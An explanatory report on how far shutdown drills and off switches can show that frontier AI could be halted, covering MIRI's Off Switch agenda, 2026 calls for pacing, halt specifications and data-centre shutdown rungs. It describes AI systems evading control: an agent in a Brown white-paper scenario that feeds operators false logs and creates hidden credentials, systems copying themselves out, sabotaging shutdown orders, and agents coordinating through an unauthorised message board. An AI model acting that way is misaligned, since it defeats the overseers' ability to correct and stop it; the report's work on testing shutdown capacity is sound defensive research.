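# Shutdown drills and AI off switches: how far they can show that frontier AI could be halted

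## What it means to be able to halt AI, and why test it

An AI off switch is the set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let people stop the most advanced artificial intelligence work if they decided to. In a shutdown drill, companies, officials or engineers rehearse some part of a shutdown before they need one.

Frontier AI here means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Such a system, or model, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training builds or improves a model. The computer processes vast amounts of data, or has the model attempt tasks, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the results. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to operate an agent, a program that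 pursues a goal over many steps. Training and inference both use compute, the chips and processing time that AI systems run on.

Stopping training and stopping inference have different effects. If engineers interrupt a training run, they can usually resume it later from the last saved copy of the weights, and finished models keep working in the meantime. Stopping inference cuts off users at once, but anyone with a copy of the weights can restart the model on other hardware.

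Large training runs are the easier of the two to find. They use many thousands of specialised chips that must constantly exchange results, so engineers usually place the chips close together and connect them with very fast links. That many chips need as much electricity as a town, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that chips are easy to count and that their supply chain is concentrated. They also list developments that could undo these advantages: algorithms that need less compute, training spread over scattered or untracked chips, and new chip industries in other countries.

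Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more pessimistic in June 2026. TechCentral.ie reported its view that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The two positions are compatible because a hall full of chips is hard to conceal, but an outside observer cannot readily tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or doing something harmless.

### Capacity, will and wisdom

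Halting AI means stopping specified AI training, inference or both for a specified time. A halt may be an emergency shutdown, which quickly stops particular systems in response to immediate danger, or a moratorium, which stops a whole class of AI work for a long time by law or agreement.

Halting capacity is the degree to which AI work would halt if those entitled to decide chose to halt it. Like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped, it concerns what would happen in a situation that may never have arisen, so nobody can determine it from the historical record. A country where AI work has never stopped may have a great deal of halting capacity or none, and its history would look the same.

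The capacity to halt AI is a matter of degree because an order to halt may only partly succeed. The order may take three weeks to stop the covered activity when the danger allowed only three hours. The time from the order until the activity stops is called the time to effect. Work may also resume early, with or without permission, which shortens the hold time. Or it may continue at another firm, in another country or on other hardware, which is called displacement.

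The definition covers only the capacity to halt AI, not whether anyone wants to halt it or whether halting would be wise. In a town that draws its drinking water through a single main, each of these can occur without the other two. If the valve turns freely but the water is clean and nobody wants to close the main, the town has only the capacity. If the council votes to close the main over a false rumour of poison but the valve has rusted open, the town has only the will. If the water is poisoned but nobody has noticed and the valve has rusted open, closing the main would be wise, but the town has neither the will nor the capacity to do it.

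Will and capacity are harder to tell apart when many parties must act together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. Each firm might choose to stop if its rivals were bound to stop too, but it has no way to make that choice or to trust that the others would keep to it. This can look like a lack of will when each firm is considered separately, but it seems better to count it as a lack of capacity, since law and verification could supply what is missing. "Will" would then refer only to what the decision-makers would choose if a joint halt were available.

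One reason to single out this conditional from the many other things people might want to know about AI comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. On its account, these institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over that labour, the institutions depend less on people, votes and purchases count for less, and losses of influence in one area speed up losses in others. This slide is difficult to observe because life may go well for people long after their own decisions have stopped being the reason for it.

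Whether a society could halt AI is directly relevant to how much influence it has over AI, because it concerns what would happen if people decided to change course. A halt is also a demanding case, since the collective decision would go against strong commercial and military incentives. If a society properly decided to stop frontier AI and could not, it would have lost its influence, at least on that matter.

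The reverse inference, that people who can halt AI are still in control, is weaker. People who could stop every system on a given day might still have little say in what the systems do the rest of the time. Dependence on AI can also make this capacity useless. Once hospitals and payrolls rely on it, a halt may be lawful and technically easy but still something no government would dare to order. Such a society would meet the definition of being able to halt AI, but Kulveit and colleagues would have good reason to call it disempowered.

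### MIRI's Off Switch

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has proposed building the capacity to halt AI before the will to do so exists. Its members believe that if developers soon build AI far beyond human ability using present methods, it would probably lead to human extinction. Barnett and Scher, who wrote the team's research agenda, want a global moratorium lasting possibly decades, which they call a "Halt". They divide it into three stages: dealing with acute danger (such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control), a pause of months to years, and then the long moratorium.

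They concede that there was no agreement on a Halt when they wrote in May 2025, so their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call this option the Off Switch. It is the infrastructure that a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would need to stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. It could have levels that differ in how long they last and which activities they cover.

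Barnett and Scher argue that even people who think extinction unlikely should want an off switch. Building it does not commit anyone to using it, and the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, written in April 2026, adds that construction could take years, which is a reason to start before there is agreement on a halt. MIRI treats it as "uncontroversial" that people should have the means to stop a technology that might bring catastrophe if they wish to.

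This is a strong argument for keeping the option to halt AI. Anyone who thinks they might want a halt later has some reason to invest in the means now. How much to invest is controversial, because a system that can find and stop AI work anywhere would give great power to whoever controls it. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and they propose multilateral enforcement and treaty duties that fall equally on all parties. When they compare scenarios, they rate the Off Switch as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for bad lock-in, where society gets stuck with harmful conditions or values. They also note that false alarms could be costly.

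Sceptics can also fairly point out that the people asking for an off switch expect to need it. Malo Bourgon of MIRI addressed this suspicion before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said "Branding is hard" and explained that an off switch is a capability to impose strict limits "should there be the political will", which he said was certainly not there yet.

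The agenda lists about 400 research questions, and several could serve as the specification for a drill: If the US president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, could he, and under what powers? What would the chain of command be? If one way of shutting off a data centre fails, is there another that does not depend on it? Barnett and Scher suggest war-gaming as one way to advance the design.

### The calls of 2026 and their critics

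In 2026 the companies that build frontier AI, and many of their employees, began asking for something similar. In June Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, had called in a post for a coordinated mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Clark told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that the industry had a gas pedal and no brake pedal.

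In late July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later 1,224, according to the newsletter writer thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

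The letter is therefore a statement about capacity, and its signatories are well placed to make part of it because they know their own companies' controls. But few of them can have tested what a government could order, or whether a rival abroad would comply.

More specific proposals came in September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though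 he said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. People can at least partly test whether stopping or pausing is infeasible, since that is a claim about capacity (and perhaps about will), but no drill has any bearing on whether it would be wise.

Clark went further than his colleague on one point. He told the BBC in September that most labs already have ways to shut down their systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*, reported that Clark then asked whether the law should require such a kill switch, and whether a third party could verify it. Such a switch covers only one company's systems, much less than MIRI has in mind. A company's assurance that its own switch works is weak evidence, which is presumably why Clark raised verification.

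Opposition came from several sides:

- President Trump called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", as Rai, in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*, reported, and argued that tighter controls could weaken the United States against China.
- In China the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI; Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quoted it alongside the support of the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind.
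- The investor David Sacks replied that leading labs need nobody's permission to slow down, and the AI researcher Eli David put the whole campaign down to the companies' finances ahead of their stock market listings. The Indian Express (2026) reported both.
- Others thought the proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and more than 50,000 people had signed a 2025 letter for a prohibition, which the AI Safety Newsletter described.

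By December Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, could write of "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Sacks is right that a single company can stop its own training whenever it likes. But his reply does not address displacement, the reason the letter's signatories gave for wanting an international effort. Another objection reported by The Indian Express matters more for testing. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, dismissed evaluators inside AI companies, comparing them to cult members reporting on their own cult. If he is right, an inspector who depends on a company's goodwill is also an unreliable source on its shutdown drill.

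### From reading the plan to a full stop

An outsider who wants to verify an off switch can choose among tests of very different cost. They form a rough ladder.

| Test | What people do | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the laws, contracts and emergency plans | Missing powers; two plans that each rely on the other | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
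| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in an invented crisis, with nothing switched off | Confusion over who decides, and on what evidence | Whether the equipment works; how people act when the stakes are real |
| Component test | Operate one part, such as the power cut-off for a single row of chips | Faults in that part | Faults in the links between parts |
| Partial live drill | Stop some real systems, such as one data centre for an hour | Hidden dependencies; the actual time to effect at that site | Everything outside the drill, including displacement |
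| Full stop | Stop everything that the stated halt is meant to cover | Almost any failure that shows up while the stop lasts | Whether a longer halt would hold |

A live drill is any test in which some real systems actually stop. Test coverage, the share of possible failures that a test could reveal, tends to increase down the table, though not at every step. Suppose a company agrees to let engineers stop one of its data centres on a quiet Sunday. They will learn a good deal about breakers and backup power, but nothing about whether a minister would sign the order against the company's wishes. A tabletop exercise with the right minister might reveal that. The cheaper tests are therefore worth running even for someone who could afford a live drill.

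Only a full stop tests all the parts of a halt together, and hardly anyone has a reason to agree to one. It would interrupt service to paying customers, research and any public services that rely on inference, and the disruption would grow as more of the economy adopts AI. A worldwide stop of frontier AI would also need the consent of nearly everyone whose consent a real halt would need, including governments that rejected much milder measures in 2026. People who doubt that a halt could work would learn the most from the test, but they are the least inclined to accept the disruption. Even willing participants would probably announce the date and duration in advance, and a firm that knows the stop will end within days has no reason to move its work abroad, as it might in a real halt.

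## Stating which halt is being tested

The long title of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives its purpose as requiring certain companies to maintain "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology". That wording is too loose to test, because it covers both an engineer stopping one chatbot for a minute and a government keeping every AI data centre in the country switched off for a year. The body of the bill supplies many of the missing details, but the question people usually ask, "could we shut it down?", includes none of them, so two people can give opposite answers without disagreeing about any fact.

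### Filling in the blanks

A specification has to say which activity stops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would ban large training runs and leave existing models running, so it could succeed completely without taking any chatbot offline. Scher and colleagues accept that if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

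Even "training" needs a definition. Scher and colleagues count any computation that optimises a model's weights, including post-training, the later rounds that adapt a model after its initial training. They measure runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Their proposed treaty would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². It would also cap post-training of models that predate the treaty at 10²³. Without that last limit, developers could obey the ban and keep improving old models. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, many with openly released weights, and the treaty would not prohibit their use.

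The next detail to specify is whose activity stops. The Kill Switch bill covers only the largest commercial systems, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the order would go to the company operating the system. That company could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. The draft treaty covers places instead of companies. Member states must declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

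Someone must also have the authority to order the halt when a stated trigger occurs. The bill gives that authority to the secretary of homeland security, who might act on a finding that an AI system had sabotaged a shutdown instruction. Under the draft treaty, a technical body can pause a training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities, but the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions. A test of the treaty's pause order would therefore have to involve both governments.

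The authority to halt a model is harder to locate inside companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the safety frameworks that AI developers publish and found a named role with the power to expand a model's deployment, but none with the power to pause or restrict it. The paper cautions that companies may have such a person and not disclose it. A tester could settle the matter by asking for a name and calling that person outside working hours.

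Ending every large training run would not necessarily stop AI from advancing, because researchers could keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. Until someone decides that, a tester can establish that the chips are idle but not that AI has stopped advancing.

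The last blank to fill in is when the halted work may restart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for when the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most of their exit clauses dealt with states that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends limiting training compute for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre has taken to build. The nominal hold time is therefore five years, but a party could lawfully cut it to four months by withdrawing.

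### Emergency shutdown and moratorium

An emergency shutdown and a moratorium fill in the same blanks very differently.

| Choice | Emergency shutdown | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Mainly inference, since a running system does the harm | Mainly training and post-training, perhaps research |
| Reach | Particular models and all their copies | Every developer and country able to do the banned work |
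| Trigger | An incident | A law or treaty taking effect |
| Who orders | One official or manager, on thin evidence | Legislatures and treaty bodies, after long argument |
| Time to effect | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| Hold time | Until the threat is gone | Years, possibly decades |
| What counts as stopped | No copy is running | Nobody is exceeding the limits, including in secret |
| Who permits a restart | Whoever can confirm that the threat is gone | The parties, under conditions they may not yet have agreed |

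An emergency shutdown fails mostly because it is too slow, while a moratorium fails mostly because some developers evade it. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to gather their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, and it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any of these from an international airport within 12 hours. That is reasonably fast for a moratorium but far too slow to stop an AI system that is copying itself across the internet. Similarly, a company that can shut down its own model in ten minutes has shown nothing about whether a rival abroad would stop training. The Kill Switch bill is meant for emergencies, but its deadline for developers to comply is "as soon as practicable", which gives testers no specific time limit to test against.

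An emergency shutdown may have to turn into a lasting halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments take no serious action until AI has done substantial harm. They then deal with the emergency and build a worldwide system for monitoring compute. Anyone drawing up a test of that plan would have to specify who keeps the systems off until the monitoring is in place.

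### The capabilities each halt needs

Barnett and colleagues mainly set out to list what governments would need to halt AI. They distinguish three capacities (restricting training, inference and post-training) and sort the technical measures into six groups. They rate each measure's technological readiness from "low" (no working prototype exists) to "high" (no technological hurdle remains). An appendix adds emergency measures, which they do not rate.

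| Group | Examples, with readiness in 2025 | Use in an emergency shutdown | Use in a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking chip shipments (high); chips that report their own location (low) | Finding the hardware to switch off | Finding undeclared chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Verifiably shutting chip factories (high); checking that new chips contain the required controls (low) | None; too slow | Limiting future compute |
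| Compute monitoring | Restrictions at the data centre (high); restrictions on consumer computers (low) | Cutting off the system | Enforcing limits on training |
| Other monitoring | Whistleblowers (high); automated auditors (low) | Early warning at most | Catching secret projects |
| Limiting proliferation | Limiting open release (high); securing model weights (medium) | Keeping the number of copies small, if done beforehand | Keeping powerful models out of uncontrolled hands |
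| Research | Tracking key researchers (high); defining and banning dangerous research (medium) | None | Slowing progress that needs few chips |
| Emergency measures | Tracing a rogue system; identity checks at cloud providers; cutting power to part of the grid | Their whole purpose | Little |

Barnett and colleagues name chip location, compute monitoring and limits on proliferation as useful in an emergency. The other entries in the emergency column are inferences from what the measures do. Almost all the listed measures help with a moratorium, and about half help with an emergency shutdown, which depends more on people being ready to act at short notice. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a dangerous system confined to data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

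The readiness ratings are preliminary and cover only technology. Espionage and the tracking of researchers both rate "high", but this leaves open whether they would be lawful or whether any government would use them for this purpose. Restrictions at the data centre also rate "high", which means that engineers know how to impose them. A drill would have to test whether they could do so at short notice.

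### Asking for less than a full stop

A specification can also name something milder than switching everything off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, grades containment by how much infrastructure it disrupts. Class 0 includes closer monitoring, isolating one system, automatic kill switches and, at most, shutting a single data centre. In Class 1, authorities shut down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cut networks or disable robots. In Class 2, they switch off critical infrastructure such as electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. As a rule of thumb, Gruetzemacher considers each class justified once the incident's damage reaches roughly the scale of the damage the containment would do.

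The same taxonomy separates two ways of starting containment. Circuit-breakers trip automatically and reset quickly, which suits accidents such as interactions among many AI agents that escalate too fast for people to follow. Escalatory measures need someone's authorisation at each step and stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. They suit cases where an AI system is working against its containment. Gruetzemacher adds that circuit-breakers should fail safe, so that the system ends up disconnected if anything compromises the breaker itself.

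The class also determines who needs to take part in a test. A company can rehearse most of Class 0 alone, Class 1 needs cloud and network operators and usually a government, and nobody could responsibly rehearse Class 2 live. Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between classes are unclear, but expects a sharp jump between incidents confined to one data centre and incidents spread over many. A successful Class 0 drill is therefore weak evidence about Class 1.

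The Kill Switch bill includes finer steps within one company. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, lists them as the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, and Anadolu Agency adds disabling a single capability and blocking suspicious accounts. The steps short of a full shutdown are much easier to rehearse, but an order to throttle a model can't be tested unless it specifies the amount.

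### Six links

Any halt that depends on a human decision has six requirements. Someone must detect the trigger, someone with authority must decide to halt, and the order must reach the people who run the machines. They must carry it out, someone must verify that the activity has stopped, and the activity must stay stopped.

Each link also has to work in time. Carlucci and colleagues analyse a command to kill an AI agent that arrives after the agent has done harm. In one version, the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning sits in a queue, which is a realistic worry because, according to the paper, both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring of their internal coding agents as happening after a session ends. No part has broken in either case, which is why Carlucci and colleagues criticise safety methods that look only for broken parts. The same criticism applies to testing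 the six links one at a time, which can miss a delay that builds up across them. At least one test should therefore run from the first link to the last.

A chain of fairly reliable links can be quite unreliable. If each link works with probability *p* and the links are independent, all six work with probability *p*⁶:

- at 95% per link, 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, so the halt works about 74% of the time;
- at 90% per link, 0.90⁶ ≈ 0.53, so it works about 53% of the time.

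Nobody has measured these reliabilities for AI, so the percentages only show how failures combine. If each link failed once in twenty trials, a tester might be satisfied with all of them, but the halt would still fail about one time in four. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each link would need to work more than 99% of the time. An automatic circuit-breaker helps because the decision and the order are settled before the crisis. With four links left, the figures rise to about 81% and 66%, but there would be more false alarms.

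Independence is a doubtful assumption. In Carlucci and colleagues' model of an AI company, one set of policies shapes how developers work, what the AI agent may do, how reviewers check its code and when the monitoring raises an alert. Under pressure to be productive, staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to reveal a problem, and all the controls weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern for a generic company from public documents and have not observed it. A halt could plausibly weaken in the same way, because managers who neglect the monitoring probably also let the emergency contact list go out of date.

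Dependence between the links can make the halt more or less likely to work. Suppose each of the six links works 95% of the time. If they fail independently, the halt works 74% of the time. If all the failures have one cause, such as a network outage that disables every link on one occasion in twenty, the halt works 95% of the time. If no two links ever fail on the same occasion, failures spoil 30% of attempts and the halt works only 70% of the time. With links that each work 90% of the time, the possible range is 40% to 90%. A result near the low end could occur if success at one link caused failure at another. For example, a very abrupt halt might be carried out perfectly but cut off so many hospitals and businesses that the government lifts it.

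So if the figures for the single links are right, failures that cluster make the chain more reliable than multiplying those figures suggests. One drawback is that clustering also makes backups less reliable. Two independent ways of cutting power that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred, but if their failures share a cause, both may fail one time in ten.

A worse problem is that the figures for single links usually come from normal conditions, and the event that makes a halt necessary may make every link less reliable at once. If each of six links works 98% of the time in a drill but only 70% of the time while an AI system is interfering with the company's communications, the whole chain works about 89% of the time in the drill and about 12% in the crisis. Testers therefore need to estimate each link's reliability given that the trigger has occurred and the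 earlier links have worked. Multiplying those conditional figures gives the chain's reliability in the crisis, whether or not the links are independent.

### A specification and its measurements

The following specification is an illustration. It describes an emergency shutdown of one imaginary model.

> If the developer's monitoring team reports that Model M has disabled part of its own monitoring, the technology minister or a named deputy orders a halt in writing. Within four hours of the order, the developer and the three cloud companies that host Model M must stop all inference, training and post-training of the model and its modified versions in every country where they operate. Other models may continue. Model M counts as stopped when no machine has the weights in working memory and an outside inspector has confirmed this from logs that the companies cannot alter. Stored copies stay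 under seal. The halt lasts at least fourteen days. The model may restart once the minister permits it in writing, after an independent laboratory reports that the fault no longer occurs.

Testing a halt defined this way requires four measurements: time to effect, hold time, the share covered and displacement. An average time to effect would hide a single data centre that took nine hours, so testers should record how long after the order it took for half the machines to stop, then 95% of them, then the last one. They should separately measure the delay between the monitoring team's report and the order, because a shutdown that takes four hours is little use if people first argue for three days about whether to order it.

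Testers should start counting hold time only when the last covered machine stops, and record who first restarts a machine and whether they had permission.

Testers calculate the share covered by dividing the computing power that stopped by all the computing power that was running Model M just before the order. That total is hard to measure because it includes undeclared copies. Displacement should exclude any work that would have run elsewhere anyway. Suppose that 10,000 chips were running Model M and the four companies stopped 8,000 of them. The share covered is 80%. If a foreign firm then runs its own copy on 2,000 more chips to serve the customers who lost access, displacement is 25% of what stopped. With 4,000 chips now running the model, its use has fallen by 60%.

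The illustration sets no pass mark for these last two figures. Testers should set one for each before the drill, because afterwards the organisers will be tempted to call any result a success. They should also decide whether customers who switch to a rival's model count as displacement. Switching does no harm if only Model M has the fault, but it undoes the halt if any model that capable is dangerous.

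## Testing whether data centres can be stopped

A running AI model needs software that connects it to users, machines to run on, a network and electricity, and people can try to stop it by taking away any of these. The developer can close access to the model or end the job. A cloud provider can suspend the account that rents the machines. Network companies can cut the building's connections, and the building's operator or the electric utility can cut its power. The later steps are less selective, since cutting the power may affect every company with machines in the building, while suspending an account affects one customer.

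Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building "could be trivially easy". *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and legally cut power to an AI system if they decided tomorrow that it had escaped its operator's control. The two views are compatible because Vermeer was talking about the physical act, while the white paper is about officials who must get somebody else to perform it.

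### When officials would want to cut the power

Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that investigators can identify. They leave aside a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their scenario, a developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where several companies rent space for computing. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

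Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more login credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

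The white paper arranges the possible responses on a six-rung ladder. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The first three columns of the table below follow the paper, and the last adds a test for each rung.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail | A test that could expose the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | Make a harmless agent misbehave without warning the monitoring team, and time the first alarm |
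| 2. Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about | Have a test team create hidden accounts, then see which ones survive |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control | Ask the developer to stop a copy that a customer hosts |
| 4. Shutting down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Telephone the operator at night, without using its own network |
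| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operators | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested | Cut every listed connection, then try to get in or out |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses compute abroad | Disconnect the building from the grid and see whether the chips stop |

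Officials would need the last rung only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has turned its own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so testers can't treat the rungs as independent backups, even if each one rarely fails in a drill.

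The agent in the scenario stays in one place, which makes a power cut more likely to work. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They also point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it. The sites that could host such an agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

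### Closing access and ending jobs

The developer can usually act fastest, provided it still controls the machines. It can revoke an access key or end a job with a command or two, so either step should take effect within minutes of the decision.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance would eventually replace it. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. It also says they should run every agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls what the agent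 can communicate with, and make the agent's traffic easy for outsiders to recognise.

Two further recommendations make a stop easier to carry out and to test. According to Heaton's (2026) summary in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, each agent should have its own identity, and organisations should not rely on the safety features built into the model. Staff may hesitate to cut off an agent that uses an engineer's account, because doing so would also lock out the engineer. Giving the agent its own account removes that problem, and the access logs will show whether the agent was still active after the cut-off.

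Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, whose comments Professional Security printed beside the advice, said that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". "Immediately" gives no specific time limit for a drill to check, but a tester can choose a night shift at random, report a misbehaving agent to whoever is on duty and time the stop. If the person on duty has to wake a manager first, the organisation does not meet Parikh's standard, however fast its software is.

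How an agent works determines what continues after the stop. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to every system and stopped all activity. The article says agents must be tested as a team. Its example is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised message board although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. A drill that stopped one agent at a time would not have shown whether the others would take over its work.

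In a thorough stand-down drill, testers would therefore keep watching for some time after the order. They could look for programs that the agents had started in the background, tasks they had scheduled for later and logins using credentials they had passed to one another. Training jobs also need watching after the order, because the software that manages large training runs often restarts a job automatically after a fault, and a job that appears to have stopped may be running again within minutes.

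The harness may also keep running after it loses access to its model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the Arizona Daily Star that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. If OpenAI cuts it off, it can switch to Anthropic's models, then to a private cloud model and finally to a Chinese one. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked.

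This seems too pessimistic. A harness can't plan anything without a model, so the providers of capable models could stop it by all refusing it service, at least until it found a model that anyone can download. The providers would have to recognise the same agent under different account names and tell one another about it quickly. Two companies could test this by running a harmless agent on both their services. One company would block it, and the testers would record how long the other took to do the same.

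### Suspending accounts and cutting the network

A cloud provider can act without the developer's cooperation because it owns the machines. Suspending an account is again technically quick, but the provider first has to decide that a paying customer's account is doing harm. In the Brown scenario, the agent operates under a billing relationship that the provider has already verified, so its activity looks to the provider like ordinary business. If the firm keeps its own machines in rented space, it may have no cloud account to suspend.

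Suspension also doesn't affect anything the agent holds elsewhere, such as accounts with other providers and credentials stolen from its victims. A provider can measure how much it would miss by asking an independent team to play the agent. The team creates, say, twenty extra accounts and access keys without the provider's staff knowing how. The staff then try to shut everything down. If they find seventeen, the agent could use the other three to get back in. A real shutdown could miss more, since a capable AI system may hide its accounts better than the test team did.

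A data centre's operator can cut its network connection quickly, because its staff can disconnect the cables. Officials acting from outside would take longer, because they must reach every carrier that serves the site. Cutting the connection stops customers from using the model and stops an agent from attacking anyone outside, which may be enough in an emergency. But the chips in a training run exchange their results over links inside the building, so the run could continue for as long as it had data to work on. Cutting the network would therefore do very little to enforce a ban on training.

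Cutting a data centre's network connections can also prevent engineers from ending jobs or seeing whether anything has stopped. They usually manage data centres remotely, over the same kinds of connection that the AI agent uses. A network drill therefore needs observers inside the building to record what the chips are doing, while a second team tries to reach a test machine from outside. That team should try the links that people tend to forget, including maintenance connections, mobile modems and private lines to the company's other sites.

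### Cutting the electricity

Disconnecting a building from the grid takes almost no time. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that when a power line failed in Virginia in July 2026, protective equipment disconnected the line within two or three cycles of the alternating current, about a twentieth of a second. But data-centre engineers have spent decades making sure that losing grid power does not stop the computers.

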